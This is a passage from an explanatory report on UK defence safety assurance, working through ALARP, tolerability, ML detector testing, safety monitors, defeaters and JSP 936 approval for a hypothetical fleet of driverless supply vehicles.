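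Other assumptions matter more. Economists normally discount benefits that arrive later, giving them less weight. The 2026 Green Book rate for health benefits in the first thirty years is 1.5% a year, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, a notice of planned revisions to its guidance. At that rate, the £54,000 falls to about £48,000, and the results still hold. But if an assessor combines discounting with DE&S's £2 million, a factor of 10 gives a limit of almost exactly £400,000, so a small change in the sensor's price would determine the result.

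An error in the risk estimate could matter far more. If the detector fails ten times as often as the engineers think, there would be 0.02 deaths a year. A sensor that removes three-quarters of that risk would prevent 0.225 deaths, worth £540,000, and the site would have to buy it even without any bias towards safety. Each worker's risk would be 4 in 10,000, still below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the fleet would pass the tolerability test under either estimate. But an ALARP argument based on the wrong estimate would be badly mistaken. HSE expects employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. For a learned detector, they should vary the failure rate first.

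If the manufacturer could build the sensors into a new fleet for £150,000, a factor of 3 would be enough to require them. The site could therefore lawfully keep its old vehicles unmodified but be required to order new ones with the sensors. HSE accepts such differences between new and existing plant because adding a precaution later often costs more and may provide fewer years of benefit before the equipment is retired.

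A required sensor may also take months to design and fit. In the meantime, DE&S allows a project to declare the risk ALARP if a quicker, less effective control brings it into the tolerable region and the duty holder agrees to manage it. On the supply site, this interim control might be a walking-pace speed limit in the loading yard. The team must have a fully funded plan for the permanent solution, and the ALARP claim lapses if lack of money delays the work. The site must also have a closely defined operational reason to keep the vehicles running, which might be hard to show at a depot with spare lorries and drivers.

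### Adding risks together and dividing them up

HSE's limits apply to a person's total risk of death at work, not to each hazard separately. Dividing up a risk can keep it with a junior owner, and The 61508 Association warns that it can also make any risk look broadly acceptable. On the supply site, someone could divide the risk of 4 in 100,000 among forty combinations of crossing point, weather and time of day. Each combination would then have a risk of one in a million, and the fleet would seem to need no detailed ALARP argument.

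The same mistake can occur between projects. Suppose the site allows a risk of no more than 10 in 100,000 a year for any worker, and a mechanic already faces 7 in 100,000 from workshop machinery. The fleet adds 4, which brings the total to 11, even though each project is within the limit by itself. DE&S therefore requires project safety committees to set their tolerability criteria with the duty holder, who can see the other risks, so that one project doesn't use up a worker's whole "risk budget".

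For ALARP, HSE asks employers to assess risk across the whole system, but also to check whether a measure that costs too much to apply everywhere would be reasonable in some places. For example, if four of the twenty vehicles work in the loading yard and cause 60% of the risk, a measure that costs too much for all twenty may be reasonable for those four.

| | Cost of sensors | Value of safety gained | Cost divided by value |
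|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty vehicles | £400,000 | £54,000 | 7.4 |
| The four yard vehicles | £80,000 | £32,400 | 2.5 |
| The other sixteen | £320,000 | £21,600 | 14.8 |

With a factor of 3, the site must fit sensors to the four yard vehicles, although the calculation for the whole fleet seemed to show that it need not buy any. Even a factor of 10 does not require sensors on the other sixteen. The figure of 7.4 was an average across both groups.

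### Too lax and too strict for new technology

Koopman and Widen argue that ALARP might be too lax for immature technology, or too strict, or both.

The ALARP test could be too lax because it requires only practicable risk reductions. If nobody knows how to detect kneeling mechanics reliably, no available measure would fix the problem, so the risk seems to be ALARP however high it is. A developer who has looked less hard for solutions would even find the test easier to pass, because the list of possible measures would be shorter.

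The ALARP test could be too strict because it requires further reductions even when the risk is already reasonable by other standards. Learned systems improve quickly, so a site might have to consider a better detector every few months and explain each time why it had not bought one.

The usual reply to the criticism that ALARP is too lax is that tolerability sets an upper limit on risk. The marshal who faces a 1 in 500 chance of death cannot keep that job, even if no further precaution exists. If tolerability and ALARP are separate tests, a system does not pass just because nobody can make it safer. Koopman and Widen treat intolerable harm as part of ALARP, which makes the limit easy to overlook.

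This reply is correct, but the ceiling offers little protection. If all fifty workers faced a risk just under 1 in 1,000, the fleet would kill about one of them every twenty years. That is 25 times the present risk and would still be under the ceiling. Few people would accept such a record from a depot's delivery vehicles. Applying the ceiling also requires an estimate of the risk, and for a learned system the estimate may be wrong by more than the margin between it and the ceiling.

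ALARP offers a better reply. HSE expects designers to compare different ways of achieving the same purpose, and to choose the one with the lowest residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Even if the engineers cannot improve the detector, the supply site can still reduce the risk by using human drivers in the loading yard. HSE makes an exception when the very essence of a business depends on the design in question, and calls such cases rare. The exception would not cover delivering supplies, which can be done without driverless vehicles, but it could cover a trial of those vehicles. This reply is therefore weaker for experiments, and the ceiling matters more there.

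HSE says ALARP does not require employers to raise their standards continually. A new detector is compulsory only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, and older equipment need not always match the latest model.

High factors are still open to a reasonable objection. At £400,000 for 0.0225 deaths prevented, the sensor costs nearly £18 million per death prevented. If the site could prevent deaths elsewhere for £2.4 million each, the same money would save about seven times as many lives. HSE answers that a bias towards safety partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This is persuasive for a learned detector, whose estimated failure rate might be ten times too low, but less so when the site has a well-understood danger, such as a worn-out crane, and would actually spend the money on fixing it instead.

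### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

The tolerability test weighs a risk against a benefit, but the people who bear the risk need not be the ones who benefit. The Ministry of Defence weighs the risk of an activity against its "Defence benefit". If the supply vehicles make deliveries cheaper, the ministry gains, while a contract cleaner who crosses their route has a slightly higher chance of being killed and probably gets no benefit.

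Stricter limits for outsiders deal with some of this unfairness. HSE's upper limit for the public is a tenth of its limit for workers. DE&S suggests three sets of criteria, with the least strict for trained people who work directly with the equipment, a stricter set for employees who are indirectly involved, and the strictest for the public. The cleaner might belong in either of the last two groups. These limits cap the risk to outsiders, who may still get nothing in return for the risk they bear.

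Total deaths can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. On the supply site, if the old lorries killed 0.003 drivers and 0.001 pedestrians a year, driverless vehicles that killed 0.002 pedestrians a year and no drivers would halve the total but double the risk to everyone on foot. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints, which could include limits on particular patterns of harm, so that breaching a limit would be unacceptable even if total deaths fell. Tolerability can work this way if the duty holder tests each group's risk separately.

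ALARP arguments need similar care when a precaution moves risk from one group to another. According to HSE, if a measure exposes other people to the same hazard, the employer subtracts their extra risk from the measure's benefit. If it creates a different hazard, the employer must reduce that risk to ALARP separately, and should not introduce the measure at all if the new risk, once controlled, is greater than the old one. HSE gives the example of scaffolding fans, which protect passers-by from falling objects but require somebody to work at height to put them up.

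Suppose the site commander sends the vehicles round the loading yard instead of through it, and the new route passes a public bus stop. The change prevents 0.001 deaths a year among the mechanics and adds 0.0004 among the passengers, so it prevents 0.0006 deaths a year overall. If two people use the stop every day and share all the added risk equally, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed each year. That is twice the upper limit for a member of the public, so the commander needs another route.

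## Evidence that a learned system meets its safety requirements

The tolerability and ALARP calculations for the supply fleet both started from an estimate of 0.002 deaths a year. On a real site, somebody would have to justify that figure, and most of the doubt would concern the learned detector, whose failure rate engineers have to estimate from trials. A duty holder needs to know how far to trust those trials before agreeing that the requirements are "adequately met".

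### Requirements that a tester can check

"The vehicle shall detect people" is not a testable requirement because it doesn't specify the distance, the lighting or the success rate, and any learned detector will sometimes fail. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise engineers to set a threshold and justify any shortfall. They add that setting the threshold takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, because it involves translating a detector's statistical scores into a level of risk. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, also warn that traditional ways of specifying safety requirements may not suit learned components.

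*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component. It suggests, for example, that a component might have to identify anyone in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93", recognise people in any pose, and work in all the lighting conditions it will meet in service.

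On the supply site, an accuracy of 0.93 could mean very little. Suppose accuracy is the share of camera frames that the detector gets right, and people appear in only 5% of frames. A detector that never reported a person would then score 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for reasons like this. They also point out that some errors are worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30, for example, matters less than reading it as 70.

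*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive a more useful requirement for a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

1. Estimate how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles.
2. Divide by the number of signs along those miles to get an acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
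3. Use the camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule to work out how many frames must contain a correct report.
4. Use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away the reports must begin.

In one example, the detector must report a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. The chance of a false report must also stay below 1% per frame, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. At 30 frames a second, that limit still allows a false report about every three seconds, so the car's decision software would have to ignore isolated reports.

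If testers average over all the signs, a detector could meet the 95% requirement even if it reported nineteen signs in every frame and never reported the twentieth. Some evidence suggests that misses do cluster like this. Bloomfield and colleagues compared several systems for tracking pedestrians on a 2016 video benchmark. The system with the best overall score missed 24% of the individual appearances and lost 22% of the people for most of their time in view. If the misses had fallen at random, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long.

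For the supply vehicles, it would be safer to score the detector on each approach to a person than on each frame. The detector might have to report a person before the vehicle comes within twelve metres, with separate pass marks for people who are standing, kneeling or carrying large boxes. Separate marks would keep a good result for standing people from hiding a bad one for kneeling mechanics.

### Where the pass mark comes from

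In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues list three general sources of risk acceptance criteria.

- **An existing system.** The new system may have to perform better than the old one, or engineers may justify a lower threshold.
- **Existing standards** for accepting safety-critical systems.
- **The views of stakeholders**, including experts and users who know the setting well. They may draw on science, law and ethics, personal experience, or lessons from the failures of similar systems.

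None of these gives the supply site an easy answer. The old lorries are the obvious comparison, but one depot has too few fatal accidents for a reliable rate. The mechanics know how people behave in the yard, but they may well want the risk to be lower than the ministry would require.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. SACE, the York method for whole autonomous systems, starts from the system's concept and operating environment and works down to requirements for its subsystems. On the supply site, engineers would use SACE to establish that the vehicle must detect people in time to stop, and AMLAS to argue that the detector does so. Both methods take the acceptable level of risk as an input, so a team could follow them perfectly and still need a criterion from the duty holder.

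Paterson and colleagues report that engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects, and that it has informed defence guidance. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a talk by a safety engineer at the defence company Thales, aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and made that assurance stricter as human supervision decreased. AMLAS mainly addresses systems that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) addresses systems that learn from rewards and penalties.

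### Data as part of the specification

Training images largely take the place of a detailed specification for a learned detector, so AMLAS sets requirements for the data too. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from the supply site could fail on relevance if the camera was mounted too high, on completeness if nobody took pictures at dusk, on accuracy if the labels missed half-hidden people, and on balance if almost everyone in the pictures was standing.

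These faults can make a test result misleading. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose reported accuracy was impressive, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. They also cite Krause and colleagues, who found that the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about eye-scan labels than when a majority vote decided each label.

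Where the data come from also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector with training images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. On a standard measure that combines missed objects and false reports, it scored 0.85 on German test images but only 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. A good result at one depot might therefore be weak evidence of how the system will perform at the next.

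Engineers should keep the final test images away from the people who develop the detector. Paterson and colleagues want these images to include more than the usual share of difficult cases, which is a good way to find faults. But this means the overall score doesn't estimate the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, engineers need to weight the failure rate for each kind of case by how often it occurs on the site. Suppose the detector misses one standing person in ten million and one kneeling person in 100,000. If 1% of the people in the vehicles' path are kneeling and the rest are standing, kneeling people account for about half the misses.

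### How long a trial without a death would take

The most direct evidence would come from running the fleet and counting deaths. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the engineers need a trial so long that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death. That happens when *T* is about 3/*r*. For the supply fleet:

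- Target rate: 0.002 deaths a year ÷ 40,000 hours a year = 5 deaths in 100 million hours
- Hours needed without a death: 3 ÷ 0.00000005 = 60 million
- Years of fleet operation: 60 million ÷ 40,000 = 1,500

If one person died during the trial, it would have to be extended to about 95 million hours, or nearly 2,400 years. A first year without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet kills fewer than three people a year on average, a standard that almost any fleet a site would consider buying could meet.

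The calculation also assumes that conditions and the software do not change. Bloomfield and colleagues think engineers probably cannot use data from earlier versions of a learned component to support a reliability claim about the current one. If the supplier retrained the detector every year, the count would start again each time.

### Prior evidence

Engineers have evidence about a detector before the trial starts, from design reviews, its training process and component tests. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the trial results. But it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody could defend such a detailed set of beliefs.

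Bloomfield and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious version that needs much less input from the engineers. The engineers might state only that they are 90% sure the rate is below some figure. The method then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose the engineers have confidence *c* that the fleet's death rate is below a tenth of the target rate *r*. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly a tenth of the target or just above the target. Reaching 95% confidence that the fleet meets the target then takes ln(19(1 − *c*)/*c*) ÷ (0.9*r*) hours without a death.

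| Confidence before the trial | Hours needed without a death | Years of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 million | 1,640 |
| 90% | 17 million | 415 |
| 94% | 4.3 million | 107 |
| 95% | None | None |

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible level. For this fleet, it does so only if the engineers are already almost 95% confident. The case then rests almost entirely on the reviews and component tests, and the duty holder should ask what justifies a figure of 94% rather than 90%.

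### Simulation and proof

A simulator can supply the missing hours. A thousand simulated vehicles running at ten times normal speed would cover 60 million hours in about eight months. Engineers can also simulate accidents that rarely happen or would be too dangerous to stage with real people.

The results are useful only if the simulated depot behaves like the real one. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulations with blocky images, moving trees and unrealistically fast pedestrians. Engineers can add realism by connecting the real detector hardware to a simulated scene, then moving to a test track, and finally running trials on the site, but they lose control and repeatability as they do so. They could run the same approaches in the simulator and on the track to see whether the results agree. Even good agreement would not reveal a hazard that nobody had included. If the simulator's designers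 did not know that mechanics kneel beside pallets, the vehicles could drive for 60 million simulated hours without meeting a kneeling mechanic.

Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Paterson and colleagues use the DeepCert tool to find how much fog an object detector can tolerate before it fails its requirement. The proof covers every level of fog up to that point, which no set of test images could do. But it applies only to a mathematical model of fog and to the images in the test set. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to use such proofs cautiously and combine them with testing.

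### Precursor events

Engineers can also count events that are more common than deaths but can lead to them. If the proportions assumed earlier for the supply site still hold, one failure to stop in twenty causes a death, so 0.002 deaths a year corresponds to 0.04 failures to stop a year, or one per million vehicle-hours. Demonstrating that rate would still take 3 million vehicle-hours, or 75 years at the site.

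Near misses would accumulate faster than deaths, and the site could log one every time a vehicle detected someone late and stopped less than a metre away. Using this count to estimate the risk of death assumes that the ratio of near misses to deaths stays roughly constant. If the supplier retrained the detector and halved the late detections of standing people, the count would fall sharply, but kneeling mechanics might be in as much danger as before.

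For self-driving cars, disengagements are a precursor of this kind. They occur when the system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. American cars had about 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018, but crash and disengagement rates are hard to compare. Google's simulations suggested that only about one in five of the safety drivers' interventions had prevented a collision.

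The trend is also hard to interpret. The reports do not record the type of road, drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the car, and some manufacturers leave out interventions they consider unnecessary. The rate can therefore fall without the car becoming safer. A military trial could avoid some of these problems by fixing the routes and the reporting rules in advance.

### Safety monitors

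Engineers can add a safety monitor instead of trying to prove that the detector almost never fails. The monitor is a simpler system that checks the detector and intervenes when something looks wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of check, which they call guards.

- An **environment guard** checks that conditions suit the detector. On a supply vehicle, a light meter could trigger it at dusk.
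- A **health guard** looks for signs that the detector is unstable. For example, it can make many small changes to the most influential parts of an image and measure how often the answer stays the same.
- A **behaviour guard** compares the detector's output with fixed limits. It might reject a report that a pedestrian has moved ten metres between two frames.

When a guard finds a problem, a recovery function slows or stops the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to build the guards and recovery functions without machine learning. These parts have to be more trustworthy than the detector, and engineers already have good methods for testing conventional software.

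The guards can still miss errors. If the site changed the colour of its vests, the detector might fail to recognise someone and keep missing them after every small change to the image, so the health guard would not flag the error. A behaviour guard can't catch a wrong answer that looks plausible. Making the guards more sensitive helps only up to a point, because vehicles that keep stopping are less useful and may create new hazards.

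Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. The monitor is a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any solid object in its path, and it misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one dangerous failure in a million hours. That rate of failures to stop corresponds to 0.002 deaths a year. The detector's part of the claim looks easy to test, because the fleet covers the necessary 3,000 hours in less than a month.

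The weak point is independence. Heavy rain could affect both the camera and the scanner. A scanner at waist height would also pass over a kneeling mechanic, who is just the sort of person the detector is likely to miss. Suppose 5% of the detector's dangerous errors also blind the monitor. The monitor then misses all of that 5% and one in 1,000 of the rest:

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.000051 per hour

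This is about 51 dangerous failures in a million hours instead of one. With the same proportions as before, the fleet would kill about one person a decade, so each of the fifty workers would face a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 500, twice HSE's upper limit. Whether the fleet's risk is tolerable therefore depends on whether the claim of independence is true.

| Monitor | Dangerous failures per million hours |
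|---|---|
| Independent of the detector | 1 |
| Blinded by 5% of the detector's errors | 51 |
| Blinded by 5%, but ten times better at catching the rest | 50 |
| Blinded by 1% of the detector's errors | 11 |

A better scanner would make almost no difference unless it also removed some of the shared causes. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using different types of input data and separate computers, and including any remaining dependence in the calculation. They give a similar warning about combining sensors. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But all five might miss an object that was absent from all their training data.

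It is also hard to measure how many errors the detector and monitor share. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 of the detector's real errors, the engineers would need to observe about 3,000 such errors and find that the monitor caught every one. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 3 million hours, which is again 75 years. They could cause errors by altering the camera images, but those tests would probably miss any shared cause that nobody had thought of.

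### Putting the doubts in front of the signatory

The duty holder would have little reason to question a figure of one in a million if the safety case gave nothing else. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, in the argument beside the claims they affect. A trial in which the camera and the scanner both missed a kneeling dummy would rebut the claim that the two sensors fail independently, while a lack of trials in heavy rain would only undercut it by weakening the support for it.

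Bloomfield and colleagues collected many of their examples of problems at two workshops in 2020. These included too little diversity between a sensor and its guard, trials that leave out critical situations, and performance measures that do not measure safety. An engineer can respond by gathering more evidence, simplifying the design, narrowing the claim or changing the argument. The evidence can also be doubtful, so somebody must check that it is relevant and that its source is reliable. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that demanding evidence about the evidence could go on forever.

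Engineers often record defeaters badly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that the records were inconsistent and often left out the reasoning. They drew up sixteen criteria for a good record and arranged them on a card that covers what, when, who, where, why and how. A shortened card for the supply fleet might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
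|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The camera and scanner both missed a kneeling dummy in a yard trial |
| When did it arise? | Before approval, with version 3 of the detector |
| Who raised it? | A safety engineer and two mechanics |
| Where does it apply? | In the loading yard, mainly beside pallets |
| Why does it matter? | The claim of one failure in a million hours assumes independence |
| How did the team respond? | It added a scanner at knee height. Nobody has tested people lying down. Repeat the trial after any retraining |

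The last entry is probably the most useful to a duty holder, because it gives the remaining risk as well as the remedy. Gohar and colleagues also want engineers to keep rejected arguments, so a later reviewer can see why they dismissed a doubt.

Gohar and colleagues have tried this new method on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear whether the cards lead to better decisions. They warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. Cards would not entirely prevent this, since a team could raise many trivial doubts and close them all. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts found in publicly available safety cases, which could help a reviewer notice what is missing, but it has not been tested with users either.

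Some doubts will remain when the duty holder has to decide. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI models, applies Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and colleagues also draw on. An engineer must defeat each defeater, mitigate it, or keep it in the case as a residual doubt. One example is a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyber attack within a day. Attackers sometimes exploit a weakness unnoticed for much longer, so the claim is probably false. The paper assumes for illustration that the remaining doubt is minor, but a real safety case would need evidence for that judgement.

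Assurance 2.0 does not set a general threshold for sufficient confidence. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, practitioners must propose thresholds that suit their system and the risks of deploying it. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence as a research topic and expect many teams to rely on qualitative judgement. The duty holder for the supply fleet might reasonably judge the requirements adequately met on fenced routes, where people seldom kneel, but refuse to sign off the loading yard until somebody has tested the new scanner there.

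## Sign-off when the system acts for itself and keeps changing

A duty holder who signs off the supply fleet for its fenced routes approves one version of the detector in one set of conditions. The sign-off also covers decisions a driver used to make. The armed forces have long approved machines and their operators separately, and a driverless vehicle doesn't fit neatly into either process.

### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

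The Royal Navy makes one finding about equipment and another about the people who use it. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that an autonomous system needs a third finding, that it is "safe to operate itself safely".

| Finding | What it covers | Who vouches for it | Civilian equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to operate | The ship, weapon or other equipment | Platform and equipment authorities defend the safety case, and the Naval Authority certifies the equipment | A car's MOT certificate of roadworthiness |
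| Operate safely | The people who use the equipment | Training authorities train and vet them, and the commanding officer makes sure they follow their training and the law | A driving licence |
| Safe to operate itself safely (proposed) | The AI model's decisions and the data it learned from | Specialists in data science, whom the present system does not provide | None |

For an ordinary lorry, the equipment authority would assess the brakes and the training authority the driver's judgement. In a driverless vehicle, that judgement is in the software, and Spayne and colleagues think neither authority can assess it. Training authorities know how to teach people but not how to validate a set of images. Equipment authorities' usual way of certifying software does not suit a model whose decisions are hard to predict.

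Spayne and colleagues use a fire on a warship to illustrate the problem. An automated system follows a fixed table in which heat and smoke together set off the alarm and the sprays. A tester can check every row. An autonomous system might also take account of a leaking fuel valve nearby, calculate that the engineers in the compartment cannot put out the fire or escape in time, and seal them in to save the ship. A chief engineer might or might not have made the same decision. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which the software would decide to seal people in.

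In their view, the two existing findings converge as autonomy increases. The third becomes necessary when a system works in a largely unrestricted environment and people very rarely override it. The supply fleet is one step below this on their scale because it works independently within a defined site.

### Interviews, layers and a go/no-go decision

Peter Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and the Navy funded the doctoral research behind the paper. Spayne and colleagues presented it in November 2024 and described its recommendations as preliminary. The paper draws on a review of assurance methods from fields such as space, medicine and car-making, and on twenty interviews with people from the ministry and industry. Most interviewees confused automation with autonomy, even though they knew the Navy's weapon systems in detail. They agreed that operators should be able to turn autonomy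 up and down like the volume on a radio. Some developers had left out manual controls and later had to add them or abandon their trials.

The interviews are reasonably good evidence of confusion about autonomy, but they do not show that a third finding would prevent accidents. When they wrote the paper, the researchers were still testing their assurance model with duty holders, designers and other specialists. The model has eight layers and is applied here to the supply site.

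| Layer | What assessors examine | Example on the supply site |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Individual calculations, where reasonably practicable | The steps that turn an image into a report of a person |
| Architecture | The hardware and software that host the model | The vehicle's computer |
| Platform | The conventional parts, and requirements for people nearby | Brakes, and rules for mechanics |
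| System of systems | Other machines and people the system may meet | Forklifts and ambulances |
| Operating environment | The place of use and its sources of live data | Lighting in the loading yard |
| Data | Training data, validation data and simulators | Images of kneeling people |
| Deployment | Results from live monitoring | A log of late detections |
| Real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects | Lost driving jobs |

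Assessors would consider these layers at each of six steps: preparing the organisation, mapping the requirements, assessing the risks, making a go/no-go decision, monitoring the system in service and disposing of it. At the go/no-go step, the project considers whether continuing is feasible and affordable, and which parts of the system need autonomy. On the fenced routes, a vehicle that follows a painted line and stops for any solid object might be enough. The site would then need the learned detector only in the yard, or not at all if it kept human drivers there.

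A system that passes receives interim accreditation when it first deploys. It receives full accreditation after extensive use with consistently safe performance, and full accreditation can be withdrawn at any time. This is sensible for common faults, but a few safe years provide little evidence about the risk of rare deaths, as the earlier trial calculations showed. Interim accreditation should therefore not become full accreditation just because time has passed.

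Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify. They see autonomy as best suited to emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated, and consider it "unviable at this time" to buy systems for widespread use that normally operate autonomously. Their main reason is that assuring a system and its training data can make it cost far more than the person it replaces. This is plausible for a warship, but because they give no figures, it is hard to apply to twenty delivery vehicles that share one detector and one set of trials.

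### Does autonomy need a third finding?

The best argument for a third finding is that somebody would have to be responsible for it. If checking the training images is nobody's job, the equipment authority may assume that the contractor has done it, and the contractor may assume that site trials will reveal any problem. A separate signatory could also withdraw approval of the vehicle's driving without casting doubt on its brakes.

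But a safety case already covers a system in a given use and environment, and how a driverless vehicle drives is part of its use. The York methods described earlier require arguments about the operating environment, the training data and behaviour outside the operating envelope. These arguments cover much of Spayne and colleagues' layers, apart from the wider social and political effects.

A third certificate could also leave a hazard that none of the three covers. Suppose one authority certifies that the vehicle brakes whenever the detector reports a person, another that the mechanics know to keep clear of moving vehicles, and a third that the detector recognises people who are standing. All three could be right, and the vehicle could still hit a kneeling mechanic whose back is turned to it. Somebody has to examine how the three claims combine, which is easier in one safety case than across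 three certificates.

Existing safety cases can therefore probably accommodate the third finding, as long as they include an explicit claim that the system operates itself safely and a competent, named person vouches for that claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), already requires teams to analyse the safety risks specific to AI and include them in the wider safety case.

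### How a signature goes out of date

Retraining can make a detector worse at something it used to do well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An overall score may not reveal it. Suppose the supplier retrains the supply fleet's detector and engineers repeat the same 10,000 trial approaches:

| Person's position | Approaches | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
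| Standing | 9,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Kneeling | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 58 |

The supplier could truthfully say that the update had cut misses by 42%, but the system is now four times as likely to miss kneeling people. JSP 936 requires teams to test an updated system's existing behaviour as well as its new behaviour, to catch such losses.

Changes elsewhere in the vehicle can affect safety even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a new operating system increases the computer's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 20 kilometres an hour, the vehicle then needs about 9.6 metres to stop instead of 7.9. If the detector reports people at twelve metres, the margin left for wet ground falls from about four metres to 2.4.

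The site can also change while the vehicle stays the same. For example, someone might install floodlights that dazzle the camera. A duty holder could easily miss this kind of change because no supplier sends a notice.

The strictest rule would require repeating the full review after every change. If a review takes three months and the supplier retrains the detector every month, there will be three newer versions by the time the duty holder signs. When an update corrects a known fault, waiting for the review also prolongs the risk from that fault.

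### Staged approval and rules for renewing it

A duty holder can instead start with a narrow operating envelope and widen it as evidence arrives. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the environment in which the AI has performed acceptably, and suggests limits on place, time or function. A plan for the supply fleet might look like this:

| Stage | Operating envelope | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to pause |
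|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two vehicles on fenced routes in daylight, with a remote operator who can stop them | Trials at dusk, and an explanation for every late detection | A vehicle touches a person, or the remote link fails |
| 2 | All twenty vehicles on fenced routes, by day and at dusk | Yard trials with people who are kneeling, lying down or carrying boxes | Late detections exceed an agreed rate |
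| 3 | The loading yard as well, at walking pace | A fresh safety argument for any higher speed | New vests, lighting or layout, or an unapproved software change |

Reasons to pause the system are useful only if someone is watching for them. Teams must monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance, but the ministry lets them decide how often. The operator must also be alert enough to take over. Someone who has watched twenty vehicles run perfectly for six hours may react slowly when one has a problem.

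The duty holder should agree in advance which changes need a new signature. The ministry requires fresh evidence after "substantive" modifications to the system that hosts the AI, and gives processors and operating systems as examples. Before anyone reuses a model, including a retrained one, the risk owner must have enough information to understand the risk. A supplier could not properly retrain the supply fleet's detector overnight and tell the duty holder the following week. The site's rules might be:

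- **Correction to a manual:** the procurement team's safety delegate authorises it.
- **New computer or operating system:** engineers repeat the stopping tests, and the duty holder signs again if the safety margin has shrunk.
- **Retrained detector:** engineers repeat the full set of trials, report the results for each posture separately, and ask the duty holder for a new signature.
- **Move to another depot:** the team revises the safety case, and that depot's duty holder decides.

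### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 covers most AI in UK defence, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, but leaves out low-risk office tools. The Ministry of Defence calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply later.

Teams must assess safety risks early in development and manage them throughout the system's life. They must also show that the AI behaves safely in conditions outside its operating envelope. Their analysis should cover the predictable behaviour of people around the system and hostile action against it. For example, a supply vehicle's safety case might consider staff who take short cuts and an intruder who tries to fool the camera.

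The ministry also recognises "assurance risk", which arises when engineers cannot assure a system as thoroughly as conventional software. If this risk is too great, the team must not adopt AI. For AI components with a major or higher risk, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get senior agreement. These requirements partly overlap with Spayne and colleagues' go/no-go step.

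The ministry says that where AI replaces human decisions, engineers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This provision could be misused, because the argument might help to show that the risk from the supply fleet is tolerable but would not show that it is ALARP.

### Ethical approval beside the duty holder's signature

Every AI project also needs approval for its ethical risk, which includes discrimination and psychological harm as well as physical harm. The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after controls.

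| Remaining ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it has proper arrangements for using AI ethically and responsibly. These officers do not test or certify systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their first year. An officer's approval of the Army's arrangements, for example, would not be evidence that a particular detector works.

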